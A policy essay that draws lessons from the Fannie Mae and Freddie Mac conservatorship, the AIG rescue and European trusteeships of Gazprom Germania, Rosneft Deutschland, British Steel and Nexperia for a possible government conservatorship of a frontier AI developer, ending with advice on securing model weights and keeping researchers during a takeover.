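Defenders of the conservatorship can point out that it was created to keep mortgage lending going, and that lending continued through the worst housing crash since the 1930s. From 2012 to 2016 alone, the companies bought at least 11 million mortgages on single-family homes, and Fannie issued more than $1.5 trillion of securities. Fannie Mae (2026) reported a $4.2 billion profit for the third quarter of 2026. The government has also received over $100 billion more in cash than it advanced, though it took an enormous risk to get it.

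The companies are safer as well. They used to earn two-thirds of their income from their own investments and one-third from guarantees, and under the conservator those proportions roughly reversed. They check borrowers more carefully and charge more for risk. Furman Center's *GSE Subsidy Abuse* credits the conservatorship with ending the companies' misuse of the advantages Congress had written into their charters to keep mortgage rates low. The essay warns that private owners could bring the abuse back.

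This is a strong defense of the 2008 decision but a weaker defense of the eighteen years of conservatorship that followed. The FHFA can limit the companies' investments, approve their new products and set their capital requirements as an ordinary regulator, without running them. Defenders of the conservatorship might reply that private owners would use their political influence to weaken those rules, as they did before the crisis. But that is an argument for permanent public control, which Congress should vote on openly.

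A mortgage guarantor can also survive a long wait. Fannie and Freddie collect fees for as long as the mortgages they guarantee last, often for decades, and their customers care more about the Treasury's support than about who works there. Officials could postpone the hardest decisions for eighteen years and still have two valuable companies. A frontier AI developer would probably lose much of its value within a year if its conservator put off decisions about new models. To stay at the frontier, the conservator would have to keep deciding what to build next, and after a few years the company would be largely the product of government decisions.

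## Control through a rescue loan, as with AIG

Ten days after the FHFA took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the US government took control of the insurer American International Group (AIG) by lending it money. No conservatorship law covered AIG's parent company, so the government demanded most of the company's shares as a condition of the loan. AIG repaid the loan in a little over two years, and the government sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, about four years after the rescue began.

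### How AIG ran out of cash

In 2007 AIG was the fifth-largest insurer in the world, with more than 70 state-regulated insurance companies in the United States. Most of these seemed sound, and the trouble came from two other activities. A unit called AIG Financial Products had sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to compensate investors if certain securities, many of them based on mortgages, defaulted. AIG had also lent out its insurance companies' securities for cash, much of which it put into mortgage investments.

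On September 15, 2008, credit rating agencies downgraded AIG. Its swap contracts then required it to hand over more collateral than it could raise. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* cites press reports that the collateral demanded was $14 billion to $15 billion.

Officials tried other solutions first. New York's insurance superintendent worked on a plan to let the parent company use up to $20 billion from its insurance companies, and private lenders met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to discuss a loan, but neither effort succeeded. The New York Fed's later account of the rescue, headed *Sample 2008 U.S. Economic Indicators*, points out that no single regulator or court could manage the failure of a company with more than 76 million customers in about 140 countries.

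### The loan and the shares

On September 16 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion for two years, secured by much of what the company owned. It relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which then let it lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Federal Reserve's *American International Group (AIG), Maiden Lane II and III* gives the interest rate as 8.5 percentage points above Libor, a benchmark for loans between banks, with a minimum Libor of 3.5 percent. AIG therefore paid at least 12 percent, or more than $7 billion a year on the $62 billion it had borrowed by October 1. It also paid a fee of 8.5 percent on the part of the $85 billion it had not yet borrowed.

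AIG had to give up 79.9 percent of its equity. The shares went into a trust for the sole benefit of the Treasury, and the New York Fed appointed three independent trustees to control it. The deal also required AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, to leave, according to CU Times' *Fed Gives AIG $85 Billion Loan* (2008). Officials presented the stake as payment for the risk, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Statement by the FRBNY Regarding AIG Transaction* (2008) lists it among the features meant to "protect and compensate" taxpayers.

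In practice the government had control through the trustees, who held most of the votes, and through the New York Fed as lender. The New York Fed sent observers to every board meeting, kept a team on site in frequent contact with the company, and could veto decisions that might affect repayment. AIG's own board and managers still ran the business day to day. The New York Fed insists in its account that its rights "were those of a creditor", which is legally accurate but understates its power.

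Unlike a conservator, the Fed needed AIG's board to accept the deal. The board agreed because the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

The first loan was too small and too expensive. Within eight weeks the government had to cut the interest rate and find more money.

| Date | Change in the rescue |
|---|---|
| September 16, 2008 | Fed offers a loan of up to $85 billion |
| October 8, 2008 | Fed offers up to $37.8 billion more, in exchange for securities from AIG's insurance companies |
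| November 10, 2008 | Treasury agrees to buy $40 billion of preferred shares; the loan's limit falls to $60 billion, its rate to Libor plus 3 points, and its term rises to five years; Fed agrees to finance two new companies that will buy troubled mortgage assets |
| March 2, 2009 | Treasury offers about $30 billion more; Fed agrees to take stakes in two of AIG's foreign insurers in place of part of the loan |

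At its largest, the government's commitment came to $182.3 billion. The amount actually paid out peaked at $141.8 billion in April 2009.

Much of this money passed through AIG to the banks and investors on the other side of its contracts, and many of their names came out only after pressure from Congress and the public. An AI developer's largest bills are for computing, so much of a rescue loan would probably pass through to cloud companies in the same way, including some that are also shareholders in the developer. Officials should identify these creditors before lending, because the creditors may be able to fund the rescue themselves.

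### The exit

AIG raised most of the cash for its exit by selling two foreign life insurers. The British insurer Prudential agreed to buy one of them, AIA, for $35.5 billion, but the deal collapsed in June 2010. AIG then listed AIA on the Hong Kong stock exchange and raised about $20.5 billion. It sold the other, ALICO, to MetLife for about $16.2 billion in cash and MetLife securities.

On January 14, 2011, the government and AIG completed a recapitalization, changing the mix of debt and shares that financed the company. AIG paid off the Fed's loan. The trust's stake and most of the Treasury's preferred shares became common stock, which left the Treasury with 92 percent of the common stock (Barr, 2011, *AIG repays the Fed*). The Treasury has never converted its preferred shares in Fannie and Freddie, where its preferred claim keeps growing. The AIG common stock carried no such claim, and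 the Treasury could sell it to anyone.

The Treasury sold its AIG shares in stages between May 2011 and December 2012, including 207 million shares for $6 billion in March 2012. AIG bought back the last warrants in March 2013, which also freed it from the government's limits on executive pay.

State control therefore ended completely, but the original shareholders owned much less of AIG, and AIG no longer controlled two of its most valuable businesses. An investor who held 10 percent of the company before the rescue would have held less than 1 percent by early 2011.

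### Did the government make money?

The government reported a gain of about $22.7 billion. The Congressional Research Service arrives at a similar figure and shows where it came from.

| Source | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Fed's interest, dividends and investment gains | $18.1 billion |
| Sale of the shares that came with the Fed's loan | $17.6 billion |
| Treasury's own share purchases | –$12.5 billion |
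| Total | about $23.1 billion |

About three-quarters of the total came from selling shares that the government received as a condition of the loan. Without those shares, the government would have made less than $6 billion, a poor return for risking as much as $141.8 billion during a panic.

These cash figures don't account for that risk, and no agency has worked out the full economic cost. The Congressional Budget Office, which tries to count such costs, estimated that the Treasury's part of the rescue lost $15 billion. A company that changes hands normally can't use its past losses to reduce future taxes, but the tax authorities let AIG do so by deciding that the Treasury's rescue holdings did not count as a change of control. AIG recorded a $17.7 billion gain from its tax benefits in 2011. Buyers presumably paid more for the shares because of these benefits, so some of the government's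 profit may have come from its own future tax revenue.

The AIG rescue was meant to prevent a wider collapse, and that goal might have justified a moderate loss. But officials who propose a similar loan to an AI developer shouldn't promise that taxpayers will profit.

### *Starr International v. United States*

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government over the shares behind most of the gain. Starr, which was owned by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sought more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Starr International Company v. US* (2017). An award of that size would have used up nearly all of the reported gain.

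In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled in *Starr International Co. v. United States* that the Federal Reserve Act allowed the Fed to lend to AIG but not to take equity in it. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on the ruling, the court called taking the equity an "illegal exaction", meaning that the government took something it had no legal authority to demand. The court awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, so the shareholders could not show that the deal had made them poorer.

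The Federal Circuit threw out this ruling in *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). It held that the shareholders lacked standing (the right to bring the claim) because any claim belonged to AIG itself. The judges did not decide whether the Fed could lawfully take the shares. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), the Department of Justice urged the Supreme Court to leave the decision alone, and the Court declined to hear the case that March.

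The result is very favorable to the government. If only the company can sue, its board must decide to do so, and a government with most of the votes can influence who sits on the board. The 2015 court's reason for denying damages would be much weaker for a developer that was only short of cash, because its owners could argue that another lender would have lent the money and that their shares were worth a great deal.

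The Fed also couldn't easily make this loan today, because after the crisis Congress restricted its power under section 13(3) to rescue individual companies. A government that wanted to lend tens of billions of dollars to an AI developer would probably have to ask Congress for the money. Congress could then also state whether the lender may take shares, which would settle the question in *Starr*.

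### Why the rescue ended, and whether an AI developer's would

AIG could sell subsidiaries such as AIA and ALICO, which had their own customers and staff and could carry on under other owners. A frontier AI developer is much harder to divide, because its chatbot, coding tools and the access it sells to other companies usually depend on the same models and researchers. A buyer of the chatbot alone would need someone to supply new models. The developer could sell spare computing capacity or a side business, but probably not for enough to repay a very large loan.

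Time also helped AIG's lenders. The Fed's two new companies bought mortgage securities when hardly anyone wanted them, waited for markets to calm down, and sold them. They repaid their loans by June 2012 and earned the Fed another $9.5 billion in interest and gains. If jhallard is right about how quickly models become outdated, model weights securing a two-year loan would instead lose most of their commercial value long before the loan was due. An AI developer's lender would therefore depend on the developer continuing to build good models, which means paying for research during the rescue.

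The Treasury could sell its AIG shares gradually on the stock market, without having to find a single buyer for the whole company. It may be able to do the same with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, since as of June 2026 both were planning to go public (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). If a developer failed before its shares were trading, the government would have to find private buyers, as a receiver would.

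Finally, ending government control did not require waiting for Congress. AIG sold insurance under state law before, during and after the rescue, so nothing was left to settle once it had repaid its loans and the Treasury had sold its shares. Both sides also wanted the rescue to end. Reports of bonuses at AIG Financial Products had caused public fury, which gave officials a strong reason to stop being responsible for the company, and AIG's managers wanted to be free of the pay limits.

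An AI developer would resemble AIG here only if the government had lent to it for purely financial reasons. If officials also used the loan to gain a say over dangerous models, repayment would not make those models any safer, and officials would be reluctant to give up their votes until Congress had passed rules to replace them. The company would then be waiting for Congress, much as Fannie and Freddie are. A government that wants to leave on time should impose safety rules through a regulator rather than through the loan, because the regulator's powers would continue after the loan ended.

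### A developer that doesn't need the money

A rescue loan gives the government no control over a solvent developer that refuses the loan. In 2026 the battery startup Pure Lithium turned down the Trump administration's demand for control. DeHaven (2026), in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*, observes that refusing is harder when a company needs a federal permit or is waiting for promised federal money.

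AI developers can be vulnerable in the same way. The government has already shown that it can stop a model with an export rule, so it might obtain shares or votes from a financially healthy developer by threatening its main product. The developer's agreement would be weak evidence that its owners benefited. *Equity as Tribute*, a 2026 economics paper, shows that owners may consent to a government stake even when the threat and the deal together leave them worse off.

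Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the government threatens a rule that would cost it $10 billion. The owners expect the government to drop the rule if it receives 5 percent of the shares. Giving the shares away would leave the owners with $95 billion instead of $90 billion, so they agree, even though they end up $5 billion worse off than before the threat. In the paper's model, a government that can increase such threats will make them just large enough to push the price of the shares down to the legal minimum.

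AIG's board had no good alternative either, but AIG's own bets had put it in that position. If the government creates the emergency and then offers the only way out, the transaction is closer to a seizure than to a rescue and would need the kind of legal authority that a seizure requires.

### Government shareholdings since 2025

The largest recent experiment with government stakes in companies began in August 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for about $8.9 billion. Much of that money came from grants Intel was already due to receive. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, valued the shares at about $40.6 billion in late October 2026.

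By then, the Cato Institute had counted stakes in 40 companies, some of them not yet final, and the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 43. No agency publishes an official list. Harder (2026), in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*, reports more than $30 billion of announced investments in nearly 50 deals.

*The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that these stakes, unlike past bailouts, are "bids for control, without an exit strategy". The White House says that the investments rebuild American manufacturing and secure critical supply chains, and that companies take part voluntarily. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, has likened the stakes to "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", which suggests that the administration plans to keep at least some of them. Jonathan Hillman, who runs the Council on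 Foreign Relations' count, makes a stronger case for the stakes. He thinks government money can support risky projects that take too long to attract enough private investors, and he calculates that the deals have attracted another $28.5 billion of private capital.

Klaassen's point that government shareholdings have no set exit is convincing, since the Treasury can hold shares indefinitely, whereas AIG's loan had a due date. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool*, which supports careful use of government stakes, makes a predetermined exit one of its four tests for using them.

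The evidence for "bids for control" is more mixed. The terms of many deals give the government little power. When the Commerce Department announced $389 million of research awards to four companies in October 2026, it asked for stakes that were "non-controlling" and "non-voting". LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* argues that the government got too little say at Intel because it accepted common stock without the protections that preferred shareholders usually get.

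But a government can influence a company without using its votes. Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism* notes that several stakes followed official threats, such as blocking the foreign purchase of U.S. Steel or stirring up public opposition to Intel's management. The government's deal to take 10 percent of Trilogy Metals, a mining company, included approval for a road the company needed to reach its claims, according to Fortune's *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026). In these cases the government's power came from permits and public pressure, and it would still have that power if it sold every share.

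The government may find it harder to sell a stake than to buy one. Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, said he had "no idea" how a future president could unwind the Intel stake without wrecking the share price. The AIG sales suggest this is too pessimistic, since the Treasury sold 92 percent of that company in about a year and a half. But Intel's share price may depend more on the government than AIG's did. Fortune quotes an investor who credits the federal stake with turning Intel around and won't buy more shares while a lawsuit threatens to undo the deal. If other investors think the same way, even a slow sale could lower the share price, because that price reflects the support they expect to come with the stake.

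### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes a report that values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March, and describes the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure. Senator Sanders's bill would take half of the company, so giving up 5 percent would pay for itself if it removed a one-in-ten chance of such a law.

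Some people want the government to seek more power instead of more shares. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah argues for a "golden share" in each leading AI company, which would let the government block certain decisions however little of the company it owns. He notes that an ordinary stake may not raise much money either, because AI companies don't usually pay dividends and the government would have to sell its shares to get cash.

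The holder of a golden share could block a merger or a risky release if the share's terms covered them. But the holder could not use that veto to run the company, so a golden share would not replace a conservator.

An ordinary 5 percent stake would do even less in an emergency, and it might make officials slower to act. If the government suspended OpenAI's main model and the company lost half its value, the government's shares would lose about $21 billion on paper. That loss wouldn't stop a determined president, but it would give opponents of the suspension another argument.

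## Temporary control of industrial companies in Europe

The American takeovers of 2008 began with financial companies that were short of money. The German, British and Dutch governments have since intervened in industrial companies mainly because they feared losing supplies of fuel, steel or chips. All of these companies had Russian or Chinese owners, who kept legal title at first.

| Company | Law | Trigger | Powers taken | Time limit | What followed |
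|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazprom Germania | Foreign Trade and Payments Act, later the Energy Security Act | An unapproved transfer and an order to liquidate the company | A regulator voted the shares | About six months at first | State ownership in November 2022 |
| Rosneft Deutschland | Energy Security Act, later the Foreign Trade and Payments Act | Business partners withdrew because of sanctions | A regulator votes the shares | Six months, renewed six times; no end date since February 2026 | Still under trusteeship |
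| British Steel | Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | The owner was about to let the furnaces go cold | Ministers could direct the use of the plant | None | The state paid to keep the furnaces running |
| Nexperia (minister) | Goods Availability Act of 1952 | Fear that production would move to China | A veto over major changes | One year | Suspended after 50 days |
| Nexperia (court) | Dutch company law | Doubts about the management | An administrator votes nearly all the shares | Until the court lifts the measures | Still in force |

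### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania, the German arm of Russia's state gas company, supplied local utilities and owned Germany's largest gas storage facility. Five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Gazprom tried to transfer it to a little-known Russian firm without the approval German law required, and the new owner ordered its liquidation. On April 4 the German economy ministry made the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy and telecoms networks, the company's trustee until the end of September.

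Russia retaliated in May by imposing sanctions on the company and most of its subsidiaries, which cut off their supply of Russian gas. The company still had to supply its customers, so it bought replacement gas at crisis prices. The German government lent it about €10 billion in June and renamed it SEFE. But banks and trading partners remained wary of a company that legally belonged to Gazprom, and the losses grew. On November 14 the ministry canceled Gazprom's shares, put in new capital and became the sole owner.

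The trusteeship kept the gas flowing, but it lasted only seven months because it gave the state no good way to pay for the losses. New capital would have been a gift to Gazprom as long as Gazprom held the shares. A conservator who needs public money for an AI developer would face the same problem and probably have to settle in advance what the state gets in return, as the Federal Reserve did with AIG.

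### Rosneft Deutschland

Rosneft Deutschland belongs to Russia's largest oil company. Together with a sister company, it holds shares in three refineries, including 54 percent of the one at Schwedt, which supplies Berlin's airport and northeastern Germany. The trustee, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains why the ministry intervened on September 16, 2022 in *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026), a notice to banks and business partners. Business partners were abandoning the two companies because of their Russian ties, and the refineries could have been disrupted if partners had refused to provide essential services.

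Rosneft can no longer instruct the companies' managers. The trustee votes Rosneft's shares and appointed the current managing directors. It must also approve any disposal of the companies' assets, and it prevents money from leaving the companies unchecked. Rosneft sued, but the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order in March 2023.

The Energy Security Act limits each trusteeship to six months but lets the ministry renew it as often as energy security requires. The sixth and last renewal, in September 2025, ran to March 10, 2026, according to *Germany* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. The ministry had said in 2024 that Rosneft hoped to complete a sale by that September, as World Energy reported, but no sale followed.

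The six-month limit made officials check regularly whether fuel supplies were still at risk. They were, so the ministry renewed the trusteeship. The limit never forced anyone to decide who should own the refineries, the decision that could have ended the trusteeship.

A US sanctions deadline nearly caused the shortage that the trusteeship was meant to prevent. In October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and exempted the German companies only until April 29, 2026. According to OSW's *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft’s German assets from US sanctions* (2026), contractors reportedly refused to sign agreements running past April. Crude oil deliveries also suffered, because refineries order them weeks ahead, and the Schwedt refinery was at risk of insolvency. The German parliament passed a new law in a month. On February 27, 2026, the ministry replaced the six-month trusteeship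 with one that has no end date, and within a week the United States made its exemption indefinite.

A short deadline helps protect owners by assuring them that temporary control will end, but it worries suppliers because they don't know who will run the company afterwards. A government could reduce this worry by guaranteeing contracts beyond the deadline.

The new trusteeship will end when the EU's ban on doing business with the two companies ends. The ban makes the trusteeship necessary because EU rules exempt the companies only while a trustee or a similar barrier separates them from Rosneft. If Germany simply gave them back while the sanctions were in force, they would have to stop trading. Rosneft has challenged the new order, but *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026) reports that the case is on hold.

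The German government would still prefer Rosneft to sell voluntarily. According to OSW, officials have also considered nationalization, with a view to reselling the refineries, but this could bring Russian retaliation and compensation claims. Lausitzer Rundschau's *PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt* reports that Michael Kellner, a junior minister in the economy ministry when the trusteeship began, now thinks Germany should have expropriated Rosneft at once. That is easier to say in 2026 than in September 2022, when a delay was sensible because the Schwedt refinery still ran on Russian oil. Having no decision on ownership more than four years later is much harder to defend.

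### British Steel

British Steel operates Britain's last two blast furnaces, in Scunthorpe. In March 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, said that the business was losing about £700,000 a day and began consulting staff on closing them. Ministers concluded that Jingye would not buy the coal and iron ore needed to keep the furnaces hot. A furnace that cools down is very expensive to restart, so a delay of a few weeks could have made the closure permanent. Parliament met on Saturday, April 12, and passed an emergency law the same day.

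The law lets a minister order a steel company to keep its plant in use. If the company disobeys, officials can enter the site and run the plant, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to two years. This resembles a disobedience trigger, except that no judge has to approve the minister's order first.

Jingye kept title, and Parliament set no expiry date. By the end of 2025 the government had spent more than £200 million keeping the works open, without agreeing with Jingye on who would own the works. An owner has little reason to accept a low price while taxpayers cover the losses. The government's main advantage in such a negotiation is its threat to stop paying, but the threat is not credible if stopping would let the furnaces go cold.

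### Nexperia: two interventions in two days

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and appliances and ships more than 110 billion products a year. The business was once part of Philips, and the Chinese group Wingtech acquired it in 2019. According to the law firm CMS, the Dutch government had negotiated with Nexperia since 2023 over how to protect its know-how, and the economy ministry came to believe the company was breaking its promises. Officials also feared that Wingtech planned to move European production to China.

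On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister issued an order concerning Nexperia under the 1952 Goods Availability Act. No minister had used the law before, according to *Nexperia* (Hennis, 2025). The order gave the minister a one-year veto over moving the company's assets, technology or production, but did not replace its managers. In a statement quoted in Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit*, the minister said regular production could continue.

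The court measures went further. Nexperia's European managers complained to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles corporate mismanagement. In early October it suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's controlling shareholder, and gave a temporary director the deciding vote. It also transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, published in February 2026, states that this is not expropriation. Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares, and it keeps one so that it can attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

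The court also says that the minister's order played no role in its decision. Wingtech disagrees and argues in its appeal that the Dutch state's involvement made the proceedings unfair, according to Just Auto.

### How the company split

Nexperia made many of its wafers, the silicon discs that contain the chips, in Europe and sent them to China to be cut, packaged and tested. One plant in Dongguan handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments, according to the head of its Chinese business in the Yicai Global article *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. On October 4, 2025, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The chips cost very little, but carmakers have to test a replacement before they can use it. Within weeks, Honda had cut production in North America and other carmakers were warning of shutdowns.

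China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19 to ease tensions with China. But the court measures, which the minister could not withdraw, stayed in force. Wingtech said it still could not take back full control, as Zheng (2025) reported in *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*.

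By then Nexperia's Dutch headquarters and its Chinese unit were already in conflict. In late October the headquarters had cut off wafer supplies to Dongguan. John Chang, the Chinese unit's chief executive, said the unit's computer systems also went offline and it lost access to headquarters' data. Nexperia denies that it stopped shipping wafers altogether and says it sold some directly to customers. The headquarters accuses the Chinese managers of taking corporate seals, which Chinese companies use to sign binding documents, and of opening unauthorized bank accounts.

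The intervention probably didn't cause all of this. The day before the order, the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on its blacklist, which included Wingtech. The Dutch court found signs that Zhang had already changed Nexperia's strategy under the threat of sanctions, without consulting colleagues, and had restricted the European managers' powers. Nexperia might have faced a damaging split even without the order. But the court dates the rift between the Chinese and other divisions to the period after its own measures, and the rift continued after the minister suspended the order.

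### What was still broken in late 2026

More than a year after the order, Nexperia's headquarters had no control over its Chinese subsidiaries and could not get their accounts, according to an October complaint reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). The company has since reported one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 from losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). That is more than half of the year's revenue of $2.04 billion.

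Each side has built a replacement for the other. The headquarters is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese unit found local wafer suppliers and celebrated its return at a product launch in August. The Chinese state website China.org.cn covered the launch in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026). Chang said that almost all of the unit's chipmaking was now local and that it had delivered more than 40 billion chips in eleven months.

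That is about 44 billion chips a year. If 70 percent of Nexperia's 110 billion products used to pass through Dongguan, the plant handled about 77 billion. The two figures may not count the same things, but they suggest the Chinese business is still well below its old size. Even so, both halves have less to gain from reuniting as they invest more in working alone.

Dutch and Chinese courts now contradict each other as well. In August, a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. On November 11, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in a Chinese lawsuit, one of which demanded all of Nexperia's shares for free if the Dutch investigation continued. Wingtech puts the maximum fines at €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in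 China. Nexperia is also suing Wingtech and others for an estimated $2 billion.

Ownership may change too. Wingtech says the court-appointed officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which it would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. Wingtech calls this expropriation. The officials deny that, and also deny that they are preparing to split Nexperia, but the court has allowed them to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake. They argue that giving Wingtech back control would endanger Nexperia because several countries are introducing export controls and similar policies.

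Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks the company's two halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). That can't be ruled out, since China and the Netherlands agreed in July to help the companies negotiate. But a reunited company would have duplicate factories and managers who have spent a year suing one another. The order was reversible in the sense that the minister gave up the powers after 50 days, but the owner has not recovered the company, which may no longer exist as it did in September 2025.

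### Applying these cases to an AI developer

No European government has used these powers on an AI developer, so any lesson for AI is an inference from other industries. Nexperia is the most useful comparison because it shows how little legal control means where nobody will enforce it. The Dutch administrator could vote the shares, but managers in Dongguan had the factory, the company seals and the bank accounts. A large American AI developer also employs people abroad, rents computing capacity there and sells to customers in many countries. A conservator appointed in Washington would depend on foreign managers to cooperate, and on foreign judges to compel them if they refused.

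An AI developer is in one respect easier to hold together than Nexperia. Headquarters can revoke an employee's access to the model weights in minutes, anywhere in the world, while Nexperia could not switch off a factory. But this works only if headquarters controls every copy of the weights. A foreign office that defied headquarters and had the weights and enough computing power could serve customers immediately, while Nexperia's Chinese unit needed months to replace its European wafers. Before taking control, officials should find out which foreign data centers hold copies and which people there can log in.

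A conservator that locks out a foreign office to protect the weights may also push researchers in London or Tokyo to look for other jobs, because they lose access to their work. Chang's description of systems going offline suggests that this precaution can quickly turn colleagues into competitors.

Foreign retaliation against a US takeover of an AI developer would probably take a different form from China's. The leading American developers mostly have American owners, so a takeover would not by itself provoke the kind of dispute that followed the Dutch restrictions on a Chinese group. But a foreign government might stop buying from a developer run by US officials, especially if its hospitals or ministries used the models. It might also order a local data center to keep serving its own citizens. A country that makes or supplies advanced chips could do more harm by withholding them, though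 this would hurt its own industry too. China's export block hit carmakers in several countries that had no part in the dispute, and a dispute over a widely used model could similarly disrupt hospitals in uninvolved countries.

Germany's trustee is a better example of how to prepare. It wrote to banks, suppliers and customers, explaining its legal authority and asking them to carry on as usual. German officials also lobbied Washington for months to keep the sanctions exemption. A conservator at an AI developer should have similar letters ready on the first day, along with assurances from friendly governments where possible. Seeking those assurances would mean giving up some secrecy, and a foreign government that knows about a planned takeover might leak it or act first.

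The energy and steel cases are less useful as a guide to running an AI developer. A trustee who buys crude oil or coal can keep a refinery or blast furnace working with the existing staff, but an AI developer's researchers may leave. Its customers can also switch to a rival's model more easily than a carmaker can approve a new chip. A shortage would therefore be less severe than the one in 2025, but customers who left would have less reason to return.

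A European takeover of an AI laboratory could look even more like the Nexperia case. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner, Alphabet, and much of the computing it relies on are in the United States. If the British government passed a law like the one for British Steel, it could order the laboratory to keep working for British hospitals, send an official to the London offices, and forbid anyone to move the research abroad. But Alphabet could immediately cut off the computing, leaving Britain in control of offices where researchers could no longer train or run their models.

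## Running an AI developer under a conservator

A conservator at a frontier AI developer would start with legal authority over the company but depend on other people's knowledge to operate it, much as the Dutch administrator did at Nexperia. Nobody has yet run such a developer this way, so any plan must be inferred from how these companies work, proposals for government-run AI projects, and the US government's fight with Anthropic in 2026.

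### The first hours

The conservator must first decide whose access to cut off. Model weights are files, and an employee with the right credentials could copy them before the conservator controls the company's systems. Locking everyone out would prevent that, but it would also lock out the engineers who would notice a theft and the people who keep the service running. Leaving all access in place would keep the company working, but the conservator would have to trust employees it doesn't know. The conservator should probably keep the models running, suspend the accounts of managers who have been told to leave, and require two people to approve any transfer of weights. The company's AI agents need the same treatment as its staff, since an agent that writes code or manages servers may also hold credentials.

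The conservator also needs a list of every copy of the weights, and some copies will be outside its control. Anthropic supplies its Claude models to the Pentagon directly or through contractors. Once a model is running there, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what officials ask it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the government took over Anthropic because of a dangerous model, it would need a separate order for whoever runs those copies.

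Security may already be poor when the conservator takes over. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders. Companies have had two years to improve since then, but a takeover creates many unhappy insiders at once. Government specialists could help, and RAND has found that without them companies may be unable to stop theft by a determined state. The specialists should be able to do most of this work without credentials that give access to the model weights.

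On the first day, the conservator should also copy the records of who has used, copied or changed each model, and give a set to a judge. These records are evidence of the old managers' conduct, and later entries will be evidence of the conservator's.

Someone then has to decide which training runs continue. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a paper on how the US government might safely run a single national project to build human-level AI, points out that pausing a run is technically simple. If a hypothetical run used 100,000 rented chips at $2.50 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost $6 million a day, which is cheap if the government fears the model in training. If the company merely ran out of money, finishing a run that is nearly done makes more sense, because the company needs something new to sell. Models that customers already use should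 stay online unless they are the danger.

The conservator is not yet in control if nobody can produce a full list of copies by the end of the first day, or if the records have gaps. If hospitals lose service, the conservator has probably locked out too many people.

### The first weeks

Researchers can leave whenever they like, so the conservator has to give them reasons to stay. Retention bonuses would work for engineers who aren't yet rich, but jhallard's account of lab wealth suggests they would do little for the most senior people. Leaving research leaders in charge of their teams has no downside unless one of them is the problem. A written promise about what the government will do with their work may matter more than either. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation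 Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A few signatures don't show what most researchers want, but people rarely help a competitor in court. Resignations among team leaders would be an obvious sign of failure, but employees might also stop putting their worries in writing, which would be harder to notice.

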